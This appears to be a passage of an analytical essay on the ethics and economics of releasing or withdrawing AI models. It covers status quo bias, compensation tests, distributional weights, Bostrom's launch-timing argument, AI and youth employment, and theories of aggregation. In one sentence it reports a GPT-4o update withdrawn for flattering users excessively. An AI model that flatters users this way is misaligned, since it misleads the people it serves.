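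People who want developers to shut down some of the AI systems now in use aren't defending the status quo either. If Druzin and colleagues applied their standard of full understanding to existing frontier models, developers would have to withdraw those too. Someone who accepts this result may be too cautious, but isn't favoring the present state. Exempting existing models would require a reason, such as the harm that withdrawing them would cause.

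### When deployment becomes the status quo

Developers face the opposite charge, that they demand stronger evidence to withdraw a model than they would have needed to withhold it from release. A developer that measures each new model's marginal risk against models already available never has to justify those earlier models again. Like the previous commissioner's water allocation, the last release can become the starting point for deciding how far the next one should go.

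Even without any bias, companies have a financial motive to keep models running, though they do sometimes reverse a release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its main models, within days because it flattered users too much. When the company removed GPT-4o entirely from ChatGPT that August, many users complained, and it soon restored the model for paying customers. The removal was a real loss to users who had become attached to the model, and that attachment did not exist before the release.

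Regular reviews that cover models already in use, as Anthropic's Risk Reports do, can help counter status quo bias. A regulator could go further and make permission to deploy expire unless a reviewer renews it. Keeping a model in use would then require action, so a preference for inaction would no longer favour keeping it. But the same preference might lead a nervous reviewer to let permission for a useful model lapse.

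### Counting both kinds of harm alike

In a comparative welfare test, the value of releasing a model is the value of withdrawing it with the sign reversed. The formula therefore favours neither state, but an assessor can bring the bias back through the numbers. Suppose one assessor counts every loss from the present state double. Before release, the possible loss is 200,000 QALYs if the safeguards fail, so this assessor approves broad release over withholding only if

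100(1 − *p*) > 2 × 200*p*, or *p* < 1/5

After release, the possible loss from withdrawing the model is the 100,000 QALYs that people gain if the safeguards hold. The assessor therefore withdraws it only if

200*p* > 2 × 100(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/2

| How the assessor counts | Releases the model if the chance of failure is | Withdraws the model if the chance of failure is |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses equally | below 33% | above 33% |
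| Losses from the present state double | below 20% | above 50% |

If the chance of failure is between 20% and 50%, the second assessor would not release the model, but would keep it available if it were already released. Unequal standards of evidence have the same effect. If researchers have proved half of the benefits, an assessor who counts only that half but counts possible harms in full also gets a cut-off of 20% before release.

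An assessor can give the harms of deployment more weight than the harms of delay without noticing, because the harms of deployment are more visible. If a criminal uses a model to empty someone's bank account, there is a victim and perhaps a police report. If a patient dies because a model that would have found a treatment is still unreleased, nothing links the death to the delay. An assessor who counts both alike measures them over the same period, in the same unit and by the same standard of evidence, which includes trusting estimates that nobody can check to the same degree for both.

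Warning assessors about the bias may not be enough. In discussions after the experiments, most of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students accepted that people behaved this way but were slightly sceptical that they did so themselves. A developer could instead ask one team whether to release the model and another team, given the same evidence, whether to withdraw it. In the invented case, if withdrawing the model would itself lose 15,000 QALYs, that loss would explain why the second team kept a model that the first would have withheld when the chance of failure was 35%, but not when it was 45%.

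## Weighing who gains and who loses

An assessor can count the harms of both release and delay and still overlook who suffers them. In the invented case, if the safeguards hold, 10 million people gain a total of 110,000 QALYs from broad release and 500 people lose a total of 10,000, which leaves a net gain of 100,000. Economists have two main ways of dealing with such losses. They can ask whether the winners could compensate the losers, or they can give the losses more weight in the sum.

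### Compensation that nobody has to pay

In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks looked for a way to judge changes without comparing one person's welfare with another's. They also wanted to avoid letting a single loser block a change, as a Pareto test does. Under the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept grain expensive. Repeal lowered the price of bread and the incomes of landlords. Kaldor thought economists could recommend repeal if the winners could make up the landlords' losses, but that whether to pay the landlords was a political question.

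When the safeguards hold, broad release passes easily, because fully compensating the losers would take about 9% (10/110) of the gains. Users can't transfer years of health, so they would have to pay in money. At $250,000 for a year of life, the American figure that Jones uses, the 500 losers would need an average of $5 million each, or $2.5 billion in total. That comes to $250 from each of the 10 million users, whose gains are worth an average of $2,750.

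In 1941, Tibor Scitovsky showed that the criterion can approve both a change and its reversal. Suppose Ann has two loaves of bread and Ben has one bottle of wine, and a change would leave Ann with one loaf and Ben with two bottles. Ann would be just as happy with one loaf and half a bottle as with two loaves. Ben could give her half a bottle and still have one and a half, so the change passes.

Now suppose the change has happened, Ben has not compensated Ann, and someone proposes going back. Ben would be just as happy with one bottle and half a loaf as with two bottles. Ann could give him half a loaf and still have one and a half, so the reversal passes too. The contradiction arises because how much bread a bottle of wine is worth depends on who has what. Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the criterion and its reversal fails.

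This can't happen in the invented case, where a QALY has the same value whoever has it. With money, a change and its reversal can also both fail the test. Suppose a release would end some translators' careers, and each would want at least $300,000 to accept this. Once out of work, each could pay at most $50,000 to get the career back. If users gain $100,000 for every translator affected, they can't compensate the translators for the release, and the translators can't compensate them for a withdrawal. The criterion then favours whatever already exists, even if the assessor has no status quo bias.

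A more basic objection is that the criterion doesn't require the winners to actually compensate the losers. Amartya Sen put this as a dilemma in *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000). If the winners pay, the criterion is unnecessary, because nobody has lost and the change passes a Pareto test. If they don't pay, the losers, who may already be poor, can take little comfort in the fact that they could have been compensated.

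Hicks argued that if a society always followed the criterion, almost everyone would come out ahead over many changes. That is plausible when losses are small and fall on different people each time. But someone who loses 20 QALYs from one release would need the average gain of 0.011 QALYs from about 1,800 more releases to make up for it.

Trade policy suggests that governments often leave losers uncompensated. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied American regions whose industries faced growing competition from Chinese imports. Extra government payments replaced only about a tenth of the wages people there lost, and very little of the money came from the programme meant for workers hurt by trade.

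### Weights on money and weights on welfare

An assessor who doesn't expect compensation can give losses more weight than gains. When the safeguards hold, the verdict on broad release changes only if losses count more than 11 times as heavily as gains, since 110/10 = 11.

The cut-off is lower when the 10% chance of failure is included. If *w* is the weight on the 500 people's losses and all other figures stay the same, broad release is worth

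0.9 × (110 − 10*w*) − 0.1 × 200 = 79 − 9*w*

This falls below zero when *w* exceeds about 8.8. If limited release causes no such losses, it is the better option when *w* exceeds 5.

An assessor needs a reason for choosing a particular weight. One reason applies only to money: an extra pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. The usual formula is

weight = (reference income / person's income)^*e*

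where *e*, the elasticity of marginal utility, measures how fast extra money loses value, like Jones's γ. With an elasticity of 1.4, a person on half the reference income receives a weight of 2^1.4, or about 2.6, and a person on twice the reference income receives about 0.38.

These weights can easily reverse the result of a welfare test. Suppose a release raises the incomes of people on twice the median by £300 million and lowers the incomes of people on half the median by £100 million. The unweighted total is a gain of £200 million. With an elasticity of 1.4, the gain counts as £114 million and the loss as £264 million, so the weighted total is a loss of £150 million and the release fails the test.

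Money weights don't apply to the invented release, because a QALY already counts the same for rich and poor. Prioritarians have a different reason for weights, which is that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. Parfit, who named the view, distinguished it from a belief in equality. Prioritarians don't object to inequality itself, so they see nothing good in making the better-off worse off.

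How much this changes the verdict in the invented example depends on who the 500 people are. Suppose the winners can expect 70 lifetime QALYs, and the weight on a small gain or loss is (70 / lifetime QALYs)^*k*, where *k* is the strength of the priority. A loss of 20 QALYs spans a range of lifetime QALY levels, so its weight is the average over that range.

| Strength of priority (*k*) | Average weight if losers fall from 70 to 50 QALYs | Average weight if losers fall from 35 to 15 QALYs |
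|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 31 |

If the losers started out as well off as everyone else, even a strong priority for the worse off leaves the weight far below 11. If they were already badly off, a priority strength of 2 brings the weight close to 11 and above the 8.8 cut-off, which accounts for the chance of failure. An assessor therefore has to find out who is likely to lose before deciding whether prioritarian weights matter.

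Economists can estimate *e* from people's everyday choices, but they can't estimate *k* this way because it represents a moral view about how much one person's welfare should count relative to another's.

### What official guidance allows

The US government briefly encouraged the use of money weights. The original 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on analysing regulations, asks agencies to describe the distribution of benefits and costs separately from the total. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) explains that the November 2023 revision added the option of weights based on the marginal utility of income and suggested an elasticity of 1.4 for them.

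The revision applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the budget office rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. Two months later, the office's director also revoked the 2023 guidance for federal programmes and restored a 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

The conservative campaign group CPAC objected that the weights were subjective and applied "demographic value judgments to costs and benefits". Choosing the elasticity does involve judgement, although the weights depended on income, not on race or sex. But giving every dollar the same weight is also a value judgement, because it treats a dollar lost by a poor family as no worse than a dollar lost by a billionaire.

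In Britain, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) still allows weights in assessments of government proposals. It uses the formula above with the national median income as the reference and an elasticity of 1.3, after adjusting incomes for household size and composition. A group with half the median income gets a weight of about 2.5. Analysts must show weighted results beside unweighted ones. They must also include money transfers in the analysis of who gains and loses, even though these cancel out in the total.

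British guidance isn't fully consistent about how fast the value of extra money falls as people get richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses an elasticity of 1.0 to compare people now with richer people in the future. With expected growth of 2% a year, that contributes 2 percentage points to the standard discount rate of 3.5%. The official elasticity for comparing groups today, 1.3, would raise the rate to 4.1%. An analyst who used both figures would therefore give poorer people more weight within today's population than across generations.

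### Weights or taxes

The legal scholar Matthew Adler is a leading advocate of distributional weights. In *Benefit–Cost Analysis and Distributional Weights* (2016), he distinguishes weights that correct for an extra pound being worth less to richer people from weights that give further priority to the worse off. The case for the first kind starts with the fact that analysts usually value benefits by what people would pay for them. If a rich person would pay £400 for a service and a poor person £100, the unweighted sum counts the rich person's benefit four times as heavily, even though the service may be just as useful to both and the difference may only reflect what each can afford.

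Many economists accept that a pound matters more to the poor but would leave redistribution to taxes and benefits. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued for this in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994). Redistributing income through either taxes or legal rules weakens the incentive to earn more, but using legal rules also gives up the gains from a more efficient rule.

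In the £300 million example, weights would block the release. The government could instead allow it, tax the winners and pay the losers £100 million. Even if collecting that tax wasted another £40 million, the winners would keep £160 million and nobody would be worse off. Rejecting the release would leave the losers no better off than compensating them, and the winners would lose their £300 million gain.

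This is a good argument if the government makes the transfer. If it doesn't, the choice is between release without compensation and no release, and weights help inform that choice. An income tax also can't distinguish someone who lost work to AI from someone who chose to work fewer hours, and one country's government can't tax winners abroad to pay losers at home. A developer deciding on a release doesn't set taxes, so it should report both the weighted and unweighted totals, and say which compensation it expects and who has agreed to pay it.

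### When weights favour an earlier launch

Giving extra weight to the worse off can also favour less caution, as Bostrom argues in his model of when to launch superintelligence. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if a launch goes wrong and more to gain if it succeeds. The old and sick are also less able to wait for a safer launch.

To test this, suppose there are only two people, one aged 20 with 60 years left and one aged 70 with 10 years left. A successful launch adds 20 years to each life, and a failure kills both at once. On their own interests alone, the older person should accept a chance of failure of up to 20/30, or 67%, and the younger person only 20/80, or 25%. Someone choosing for both has to decide how to combine their interests:

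| How the assessor counts the two people | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Every year equally | 36% |
| The older person's gains and losses double | 43% |
| The younger person's gains and losses double | 32% |
| Priority for people whose whole lives turn out short | 23% |

The second row supports Bostrom's conclusion only if the older person counts as worse off. That holds if being badly off means having few years left. If it means having lived few years so far, the younger person has the stronger claim.

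Bostrom rejects this second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a medicine that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He doubts that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less. He finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans, adding the years people have already lived to those they can expect without a launch. In rich countries, he thinks these totals are lowest for people around 80, so comparing lifespans also favours an earlier launch overall.

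Bostrom also considers the "full cup" view, that living much beyond 70 adds little to a life. On this view, the best launch date would be significantly later, because the young risk losing the years that matter most. He replies that people value old age less because it now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might remove. In one study, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over were willing to give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health.

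The last row of the table raises a different problem for Bostrom's argument. It keeps his comparison of whole lifespans but applies the priority to the lifespans people end up with, using the logarithm of each. Both people would live to 80 without a launch, so neither starts out worse off. But a failed launch kills one at 20 and the other at 70, and the death at 20 counts as far worse. The acceptable risk falls from 36% to 23%. This version also gives the same answer as Bostrom about the medicine, because both children would live to 30 without it and to 50 with it.

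How much risk the worse off should accept also depends on whether they would share in the benefits. Someone with 30 years left who is sure to receive the extra 20 years should accept a risk of up to 40%. If a successful launch gives them only a 50% chance of those extra years, the limit falls to 25%. Poor people may face the same danger as everyone else but wait longer for the treatments. Bostrom sets aside the question of which countries and people would benefit most, so his argument for an earlier launch assumes an answer that he hasn't defended.

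### Young workers in exposed jobs

Researchers have already looked for workers who lose from AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the American payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy, so the loss to young workers would be hidden in total employment.

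The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, which is the study's best evidence that AI plays a part. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

They have good reasons for caution. Without controls, employment in the most exposed group fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed group. Controlling for the share of workers in each occupation with a college degree halves this to 9 points. With further controls for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points and no longer statistically significant. But these controls may remove part of a real effect, because AI may be best at replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Some of the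 differences between occupations also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work explains more of the decline in junior hiring than AI does. Remote work makes junior staff harder to supervise and train, and it spread through many of the same occupations that are exposed to AI. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they tested exposure to AI and to remote work separately, each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level they couldn't distinguish from zero.

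Brynjolfsson and colleagues then added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their analysis, and the 18-point gap fell only to 15. Brynjolfsson and colleagues track how many young people American firms employ, up to June 2026, while Lambert and Schindler track what share of new hires are junior, up to 2025. An effect of AI that appeared late would be easier to see in the Brynjolfsson data.

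The timing of the decline in junior hiring suggests that remote work is at least partly responsible. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports that the relative decline began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. As its title suggests, though, remote work may also have made it easier for AI to take over junior tasks. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

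Using the newest American data, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in the summer of 2026 relative to either earlier summers or older graduates. The result held when they included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

European evidence is also mixed. Bertheau (2026), in *L’IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes*, reports that permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds in France have fallen by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. According to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026), Germany's ifo Institute found that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell from about 279,000 to 239,000. But Eurofound, an EU agency,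 looked at all 27 member states and found no disproportionate effect on the young.

An assessor could reasonably conclude that young people are losing opportunities in exposed occupations, that AI probably explains some of this, and that nobody knows how much. The weighted result depends heavily on AI's share of the losses and on which income the assessor uses. Suppose a release raises the incomes of people earning twice the median by a total of £400 million, while 10,000 graduates each lose £25,000 because they start work a year late. The table uses the British elasticity of 1.3.

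| Income used for the graduates' weight | Weighted gain | Weighted loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year's, half the median | £162 million | £616 million | −£453 million |
| Lifetime average, 1.5 times the median | £162 million | £148 million | +£15 million |

If AI caused only half of the graduates' loss, the release would still fail on this year's income by £145 million. Lifetime income is usually the better guide for people at the start of well-paid careers. But a bad start can reduce earnings for many years, so the assessor can't assume these graduates will catch up.

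### Proposals to pay the losers

Some proposals would fund compensation from the profits of AI companies. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggests that developers promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In its example, a developer gives nothing on annual profit up to 0.1% of world output, now over $100 billion, then 1% of profit in the next bracket and higher shares in the brackets above. This might spread the wealth of a company that came to dominate the economy, but it would pay nothing to people who lost work while AI companies were still making smaller profits or losses.

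Altman's essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) proposes an annual tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies and privately held land. Every American adult would receive an equal share of the revenue, which he estimated could reach about $13,500 a year within a decade. Nobody would have to prove that AI had harmed them. But someone who lost $40,000 a year to AI would still be $26,500 short, while someone who gained from AI would receive the same payment.

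In 2025, Amodei suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue AI companies earn from people's use of their models. On $100 billion of revenue, this would raise $3 billion, or about $11 for each American adult. The same sum would give 100,000 displaced workers $30,000 each, but only if the government could identify them.

The American programme for workers who lose jobs to foreign trade shows how difficult that can be. It offered retraining and income support, and gave some older workers part of the difference if their new jobs paid less. Applicants had to show that they had lost a job because of trade. Anthropic included a similar programme for AI in a list of policy ideas in 2025. But if AI mainly leads firms to hire fewer young people, many of those who lose from it will not have lost a job. A subsidy for hiring or training beginners would reach more of them. It would also help if remote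 work, rather than AI, were the real cause of the fall in hiring, though better supervision of remote staff might then be cheaper.

When losers can identify a specific wrong, courts can make companies pay. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies. The settlement did not cover any income that authors might lose because readers or publishers turn to AI.

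In the invented case, the developer would also struggle to afford full compensation. If each of the 10 million users paid $20 a month, its annual revenue would be $2.4 billion, slightly less than the $2.5 billion needed to compensate the 500 losers. A 3% tax on that revenue would give each loser $144,000, less than 3% of the average loss. The winners' gains are worth $27.5 billion, more than enough to cover the full amount, but most of those gains are in health, and neither the developer nor a tax on its revenue would collect more than a small part of them.

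## Judging severe harm to a few identifiable people

If nobody compensates the 500 people who lose from broad release, the developer has to justify the release to them in some other way. Suppose the safeguards hold and all 10 million users benefit equally. Then for each person who loses 20 healthy years, 20,000 users gain about four days each, or about 220 years in total.

The total settles the matter only if small gains to different people can together outweigh one person's large loss. Philosophers call this kind of adding "aggregation" and disagree about when it is legitimate.

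### Full aggregation

Alastair Norcross thinks it is always legitimate to add up small harms to many people and weigh the total against a severe harm to one person. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), he argued that preventing enough headaches can be better than saving a life, and that most people already accept something similar. Lower speed limits would save lives, but people oppose them because millions of journeys would take slightly longer.

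A chain of small steps leads to the same conclusion. In the first outcome, 500 people each lose 20 years. It would be worse if 1,200 people each lost 10 years, since there would be 2.4 times as many victims and each loss would still be terrible. It would be worse still if 2,880 people each lost five years. After 11 such steps, about 7.6 million people each lose a little under four days. If every outcome in the chain is worse than the one before, the last is worse than the first. Depriving 10 million people of four days each would then be worse than letting 500 people lose 20 years each.

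Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the steps or deny that "worse than" carries over from one end of the chain to the other. Both options are awkward, but full aggregation also has an awkward result, because it counts every benefit, however small. One extra minute of health for each of 10.6 million people would outweigh 20 healthy years of one person's life.

### Taurek's doubt about numbers

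Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argued that if a rescuer can save either five strangers or one, the difference in numbers is not in itself a reason to save the five. He would toss a coin to give all six people the same chance. He reasoned that if five people die, each loses only their own life, so nobody suffers the combined loss.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that equal concern for people is why numbers matter: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He also disputed Taurek's argument that, because someone may save their own arm instead of a stranger's life, a third person may make the same choice on their behalf. Morality may permit people to favour themselves without permitting others to favour them. Even if a user may put their own four days first, it does not follow that a developer choosing for everyone may put them first.

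On Taurek's view, the 10 million users do not outweigh the 500, but the 500 do not outweigh one person either. If the developer could protect all 500 only by exposing one other user to the same loss, the fact that more people would be protected would not be a reason to do so. Most people cannot accept this, including most of those who think the 500 have a strong complaint against the release.

### Scanlon's transmitter room

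T. M. Scanlon tried to protect people like the 500 without accepting Taurek's conclusion. His book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) is the best-known statement of contractualism, the view that an act is permitted only under principles that no affected person could reasonably reject. Applying it means comparing individuals' objections one at a time, without adding them together.

Scanlon imagines that electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him very painful shocks. The station can free him only by interrupting its broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks the station should free Jones immediately, whether a million or a hundred million people are watching, because no viewer has an objection anywhere near as strong as Jones's.

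If the developer already knew the names of the 500 people, the release would look very similar. No user's objection to missing four days in full health compares with an objection to losing 20 years, so the developer should withhold the model or find a way to protect those people.

However, construction workers sometimes die building television transmitters, and Scanlon does not think this makes television wrong. He allows people to carry on useful activities that will eventually hurt someone if they take reasonable precautions, since avoiding every such risk would be too great a burden. The 500 may therefore be more like the construction workers than like Jones, depending on what the developer knows about them beforehand.

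### Counting only the claims that are large enough

Many philosophers want a position between Norcross and Scanlon. Hart gives the usual examples in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. It is not wrong to treat a large number of people facing paraplegia instead of one dying man, but it would be wrong to let him die to save any number of fingers. Under limited aggregation, this is because many smaller claims can outweigh a large one only if each is serious enough to be relevant to it.

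Frances Kamm developed an early version of this idea, on which it would be disrespectful to a dying person even to take someone else's finger into account. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a more precise rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Patrick Tomlin sets out its steps in *On Limited Aggregation*:

1. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help.
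2. Claims compete if the decision-maker cannot satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more its holder would gain, and the worse off they would otherwise be.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. The decision-maker should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, counting each according to its strength.

This leaves open how strong a relevant claim must be. Voorhoeve, in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, suggests counting a claim if one could sympathise with a person's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. Most people can sympathise with someone who would rather keep the use of their legs than save a stranger's life. It is much harder to sympathise with someone who insists on four extra days when another person would lose 20 years of health as a result. On this test,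 the claims of the 10 million are irrelevant and the 500 take priority.

But the four days are an average, and a few people could receive most or all of the benefit. For example, the same 110,000 QALYs could go entirely to 5,500 patients who each gain 20 years because the model helps doctors find a treatment. Those patients' claims are as strong as those of the 500. The table assumes that a 20-year gain is relevant and a gain of a few days is not.

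| How people receive the 110,000 QALYs | Full aggregation | Limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million people gain four days each | Release | Withhold |
| 400 patients gain 20 years each, and everyone else shares the rest | Release | Withhold |
| 600 patients gain 20 years each, and everyone else shares the rest | Release | Release |
| 5,500 patients gain 20 years each | Release | Release |

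Limited aggregation therefore favours release if slightly more than 9% of the benefits come in amounts as large as the losses. An assessor who reports only the average gain omits this share, which decides the result. The table also gives equal weight to claims to be helped and claims not to be harmed, which defenders of rights would dispute.

### Horton's objections

Joe Horton argues that limited aggregation leads to contradictions. Hart illustrates one of Horton's arguments, from 2018, with a hospital that can treat only one of two wards. Ward A has a dying man and Ward B has 1,000 people who will each lose a finger, so the hospital chooses Ward A. Then 100 people facing paraplegia arrive in Ward A, and five people facing the loss of a limb arrive in Ward B. Under some versions of limited aggregation, the hospital should now switch to Ward B, because five limbs outweigh the man's life and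 1,000 fingers outweigh 100 cases of paraplegia. This is absurd, since the new arrivals strengthened the case for Ward A far more than the case for Ward B.

Hart agrees that these versions are unacceptable, but points out that other versions still lead to choosing Ward A. He thinks a related problem affects every version. If the hospital makes two separate choices, saving the five limbs takes priority over saving the life, and saving the 1,000 fingers takes priority over preventing the paraplegia. If it has to make a single choice between saving all the limbs and fingers and helping the other two patients, saving the life and preventing the paraplegia should take priority.

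He is willing to accept this result. Claims can affect one another, and losing a finger matters less in a choice that also involves somebody's life. Similarly, a football team can be worse than its rival in every position and still win because its players work well together. The problem for a developer is that the verdict may depend on how it divides the decision. It could approve each of a model's features separately and then have to reject the model that contains them all.

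Horton (2020) gives another argument, based on risk, in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, restates it using an imaginary power to cure headaches by snapping your fingers. If one snap cures one headache with a one-in-a-zillion chance of killing someone, you should snap, just as you may drive to the shops to buy someone aspirin. If one snap cures a zillion headaches but is certain to kill someone, a believer in limited aggregation says you must not snap. But a zillion snaps of the first kind can have the same result as one of the second.

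A developer that gives people access one at a time is in a similar position. Each new user gains four days and adds a 1 in 20,000 chance that someone loses 20 years, which is an expected loss of about nine hours. Each decision looks right by itself. But after 10 million of them, about 500 people have each lost 20 years. Limited aggregation would have ruled out this outcome if the developer had chosen it in one step.

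Wu shows that the problem does not depend on risk and traces it to the assumption that a series of right choices must add up to a right outcome. He thinks this assumption conflicts with ordinary moral beliefs. According to those beliefs, a person should endure one more second of great pain if it spares a hundred people an hour of it, but is not required to endure decades of pain for such a purpose, even though enough single seconds add up to decades.

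This is a fair reply to the charge of contradiction, but it leaves open which user the developer should stop at. In practice, a developer can avoid the question by judging the whole release at the start, when it sets its access policy anyway.

### Prospects and outcomes

Most of these arguments treat the 500 as people the developer could identify, but usually it will know only that a release of this size is likely to harm about 500 users. Contractualists disagree about how to assess people's objections in such cases. The ex ante view bases each person's objection on their prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while the ex post view bases it on how people actually fare.

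If all 10 million users face the same risk, each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing 20 years. The expected loss is nine hours and the gain is four days, so everyone has a reason to accept. The prospects change if the developer knows the victims will all come from a particular group, such as people with a certain illness.

| Group the 500 victims will come from | Each member's risk | Expected loss from the harm | Net prospect, with the four-day gain |
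|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million users | 1 in 20,000 | 9 hours | Gain of 3.7 days |
| 1 million users | 1 in 2,000 | 3.7 days | Gain of 9 hours |
| 100,000 users | 1 in 200 | 37 days | Loss of 32 days |
| 5,000 users | 1 in 10 | 2 years | Loss of almost 2 years |
| 500 users | Certain | 20 years | Loss of almost 20 years |

Every row has the same net total of 100,000 QALYs, so a comparative welfare test can't distinguish between them. On the ex ante view, members of the group have a complaint once the group is smaller than about 909,000, because they then expect to lose overall. Their complaint becomes the strongest once the group is smaller than about 455,000, because each member then expects to lose more than the four days that other users would miss if the developer withheld the model. A member of a group of 5,000 expects to lose almost two years.

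These figures assume that the safeguards hold. If the safeguards had a 10% chance of failing, and the losses from a failure fell equally on the same 10 million people, each person in the first row would still expect to gain about two and a half days.

### Frick's defence of the ex ante view

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view with a case in which a deadly virus threatens a million children. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. A second would give each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of none, so about 1,000 children would die.

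A doctor with only one child to treat could justify the second vaccine to that child as a good gamble in the child's own interest. Frick argues that if this is true of each child separately, treating a million at once gives no child a new complaint. On this argument, the second vaccine is permissible even though the doctor can be practically certain that some children will die.

A third vaccine would completely protect 999,000 children but would certainly fail in 1,000 whom doctors can identify by a genetic trait. About the same number would die as with the second vaccine. But those 1,000 children have no chance of being protected by the third vaccine, so the doctor should choose the one that causes a limp. Numbers still matter on this view, because more victims in a group of a given size means a higher risk for each member, but nobody has to add up benefits to different people.

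The second vaccine is hard to justify on the ex post view. If the doctor uses it, about 1,000 children die who would have lived with a limp, and their complaint is stronger than any surviving child's would have been about a paralysed leg. A strict ex post contractualist would therefore have to choose the first vaccine. The same reasoning would seem to rule out roads, air travel and most medicines, since each leaves a few people with a loss far greater than anyone would suffer without it.

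Critics have found serious problems with the ex ante view too. Suppose a sealed envelope lists the 500 future victims. All 10 million users have good prospects while the envelope is closed, but 500 of them could object if the developer opened it. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue that people should decide as they would with full information. The developer already knows that it would refuse to release the model if it read the names, whichever names they were, so not having read them seems a poor reason to release it.

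The ex ante side can reply that every user, thinking only of their own interests, would ask the developer to release the model without opening the envelope. Refusing in order to protect the unknown 500 would override what all 10 million users want, including those 500. This may be the deepest disagreement between the two sides, and neither has an argument that the other must accept.

Another objection concerns deliberate harm. Suppose the developer could produce the same benefits through an experiment that takes 20 healthy years from each of 500 users chosen by lot. Everyone's prospects beforehand would be the same as with the release, but hardly anyone would allow the experiment. Frick answers by dividing such plans into stages and requiring each stage to be justifiable to everyone at the time. Once the lot has selected the 500 people, the developer could not justify the experiment to them.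 In an ordinary release, the developer may never have to act against someone it knows will suffer.

This answer places a demand on companies that run models on their own computers, because they keep acting after release. If a company's monitoring shows that a particular user is in danger, continuing the conversation unchanged is a new stage. The company must be able to justify that stage to the user, and it can't do so by citing the good odds everyone had on the release date.

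The ex ante view could also reward ignorance. A developer that never investigates which users are most vulnerable can say that everyone faces the same 1 in 20,000 risk. Defenders of the view can avoid this by using the prospects that a reasonable investigation would have revealed. If the developer could have discovered the group of 5,000 with a few weeks of testing, it should treat those people as facing a 10% risk whether or not it ran the tests.

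In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Korbinian Rüger argues that ex ante contractualism has implications contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should return to an ex post approach. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes as a compromise an ex post view that counts both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under. On this view, forbidding the second vaccine would burden every child who had to live with the consequences, but someone would still have to decide how heavy that burden is compared with a death.

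The two views give different verdicts on the release in the first row of the table but the same verdict in the last two. If a developer knows that 500 victims will come from a group of 5,000, members of that group have the strongest objection whether we judge by prospects or by outcomes. Only someone who adds up the four-day gains could approve broad release without first protecting them.

### Sympathy for identified victims

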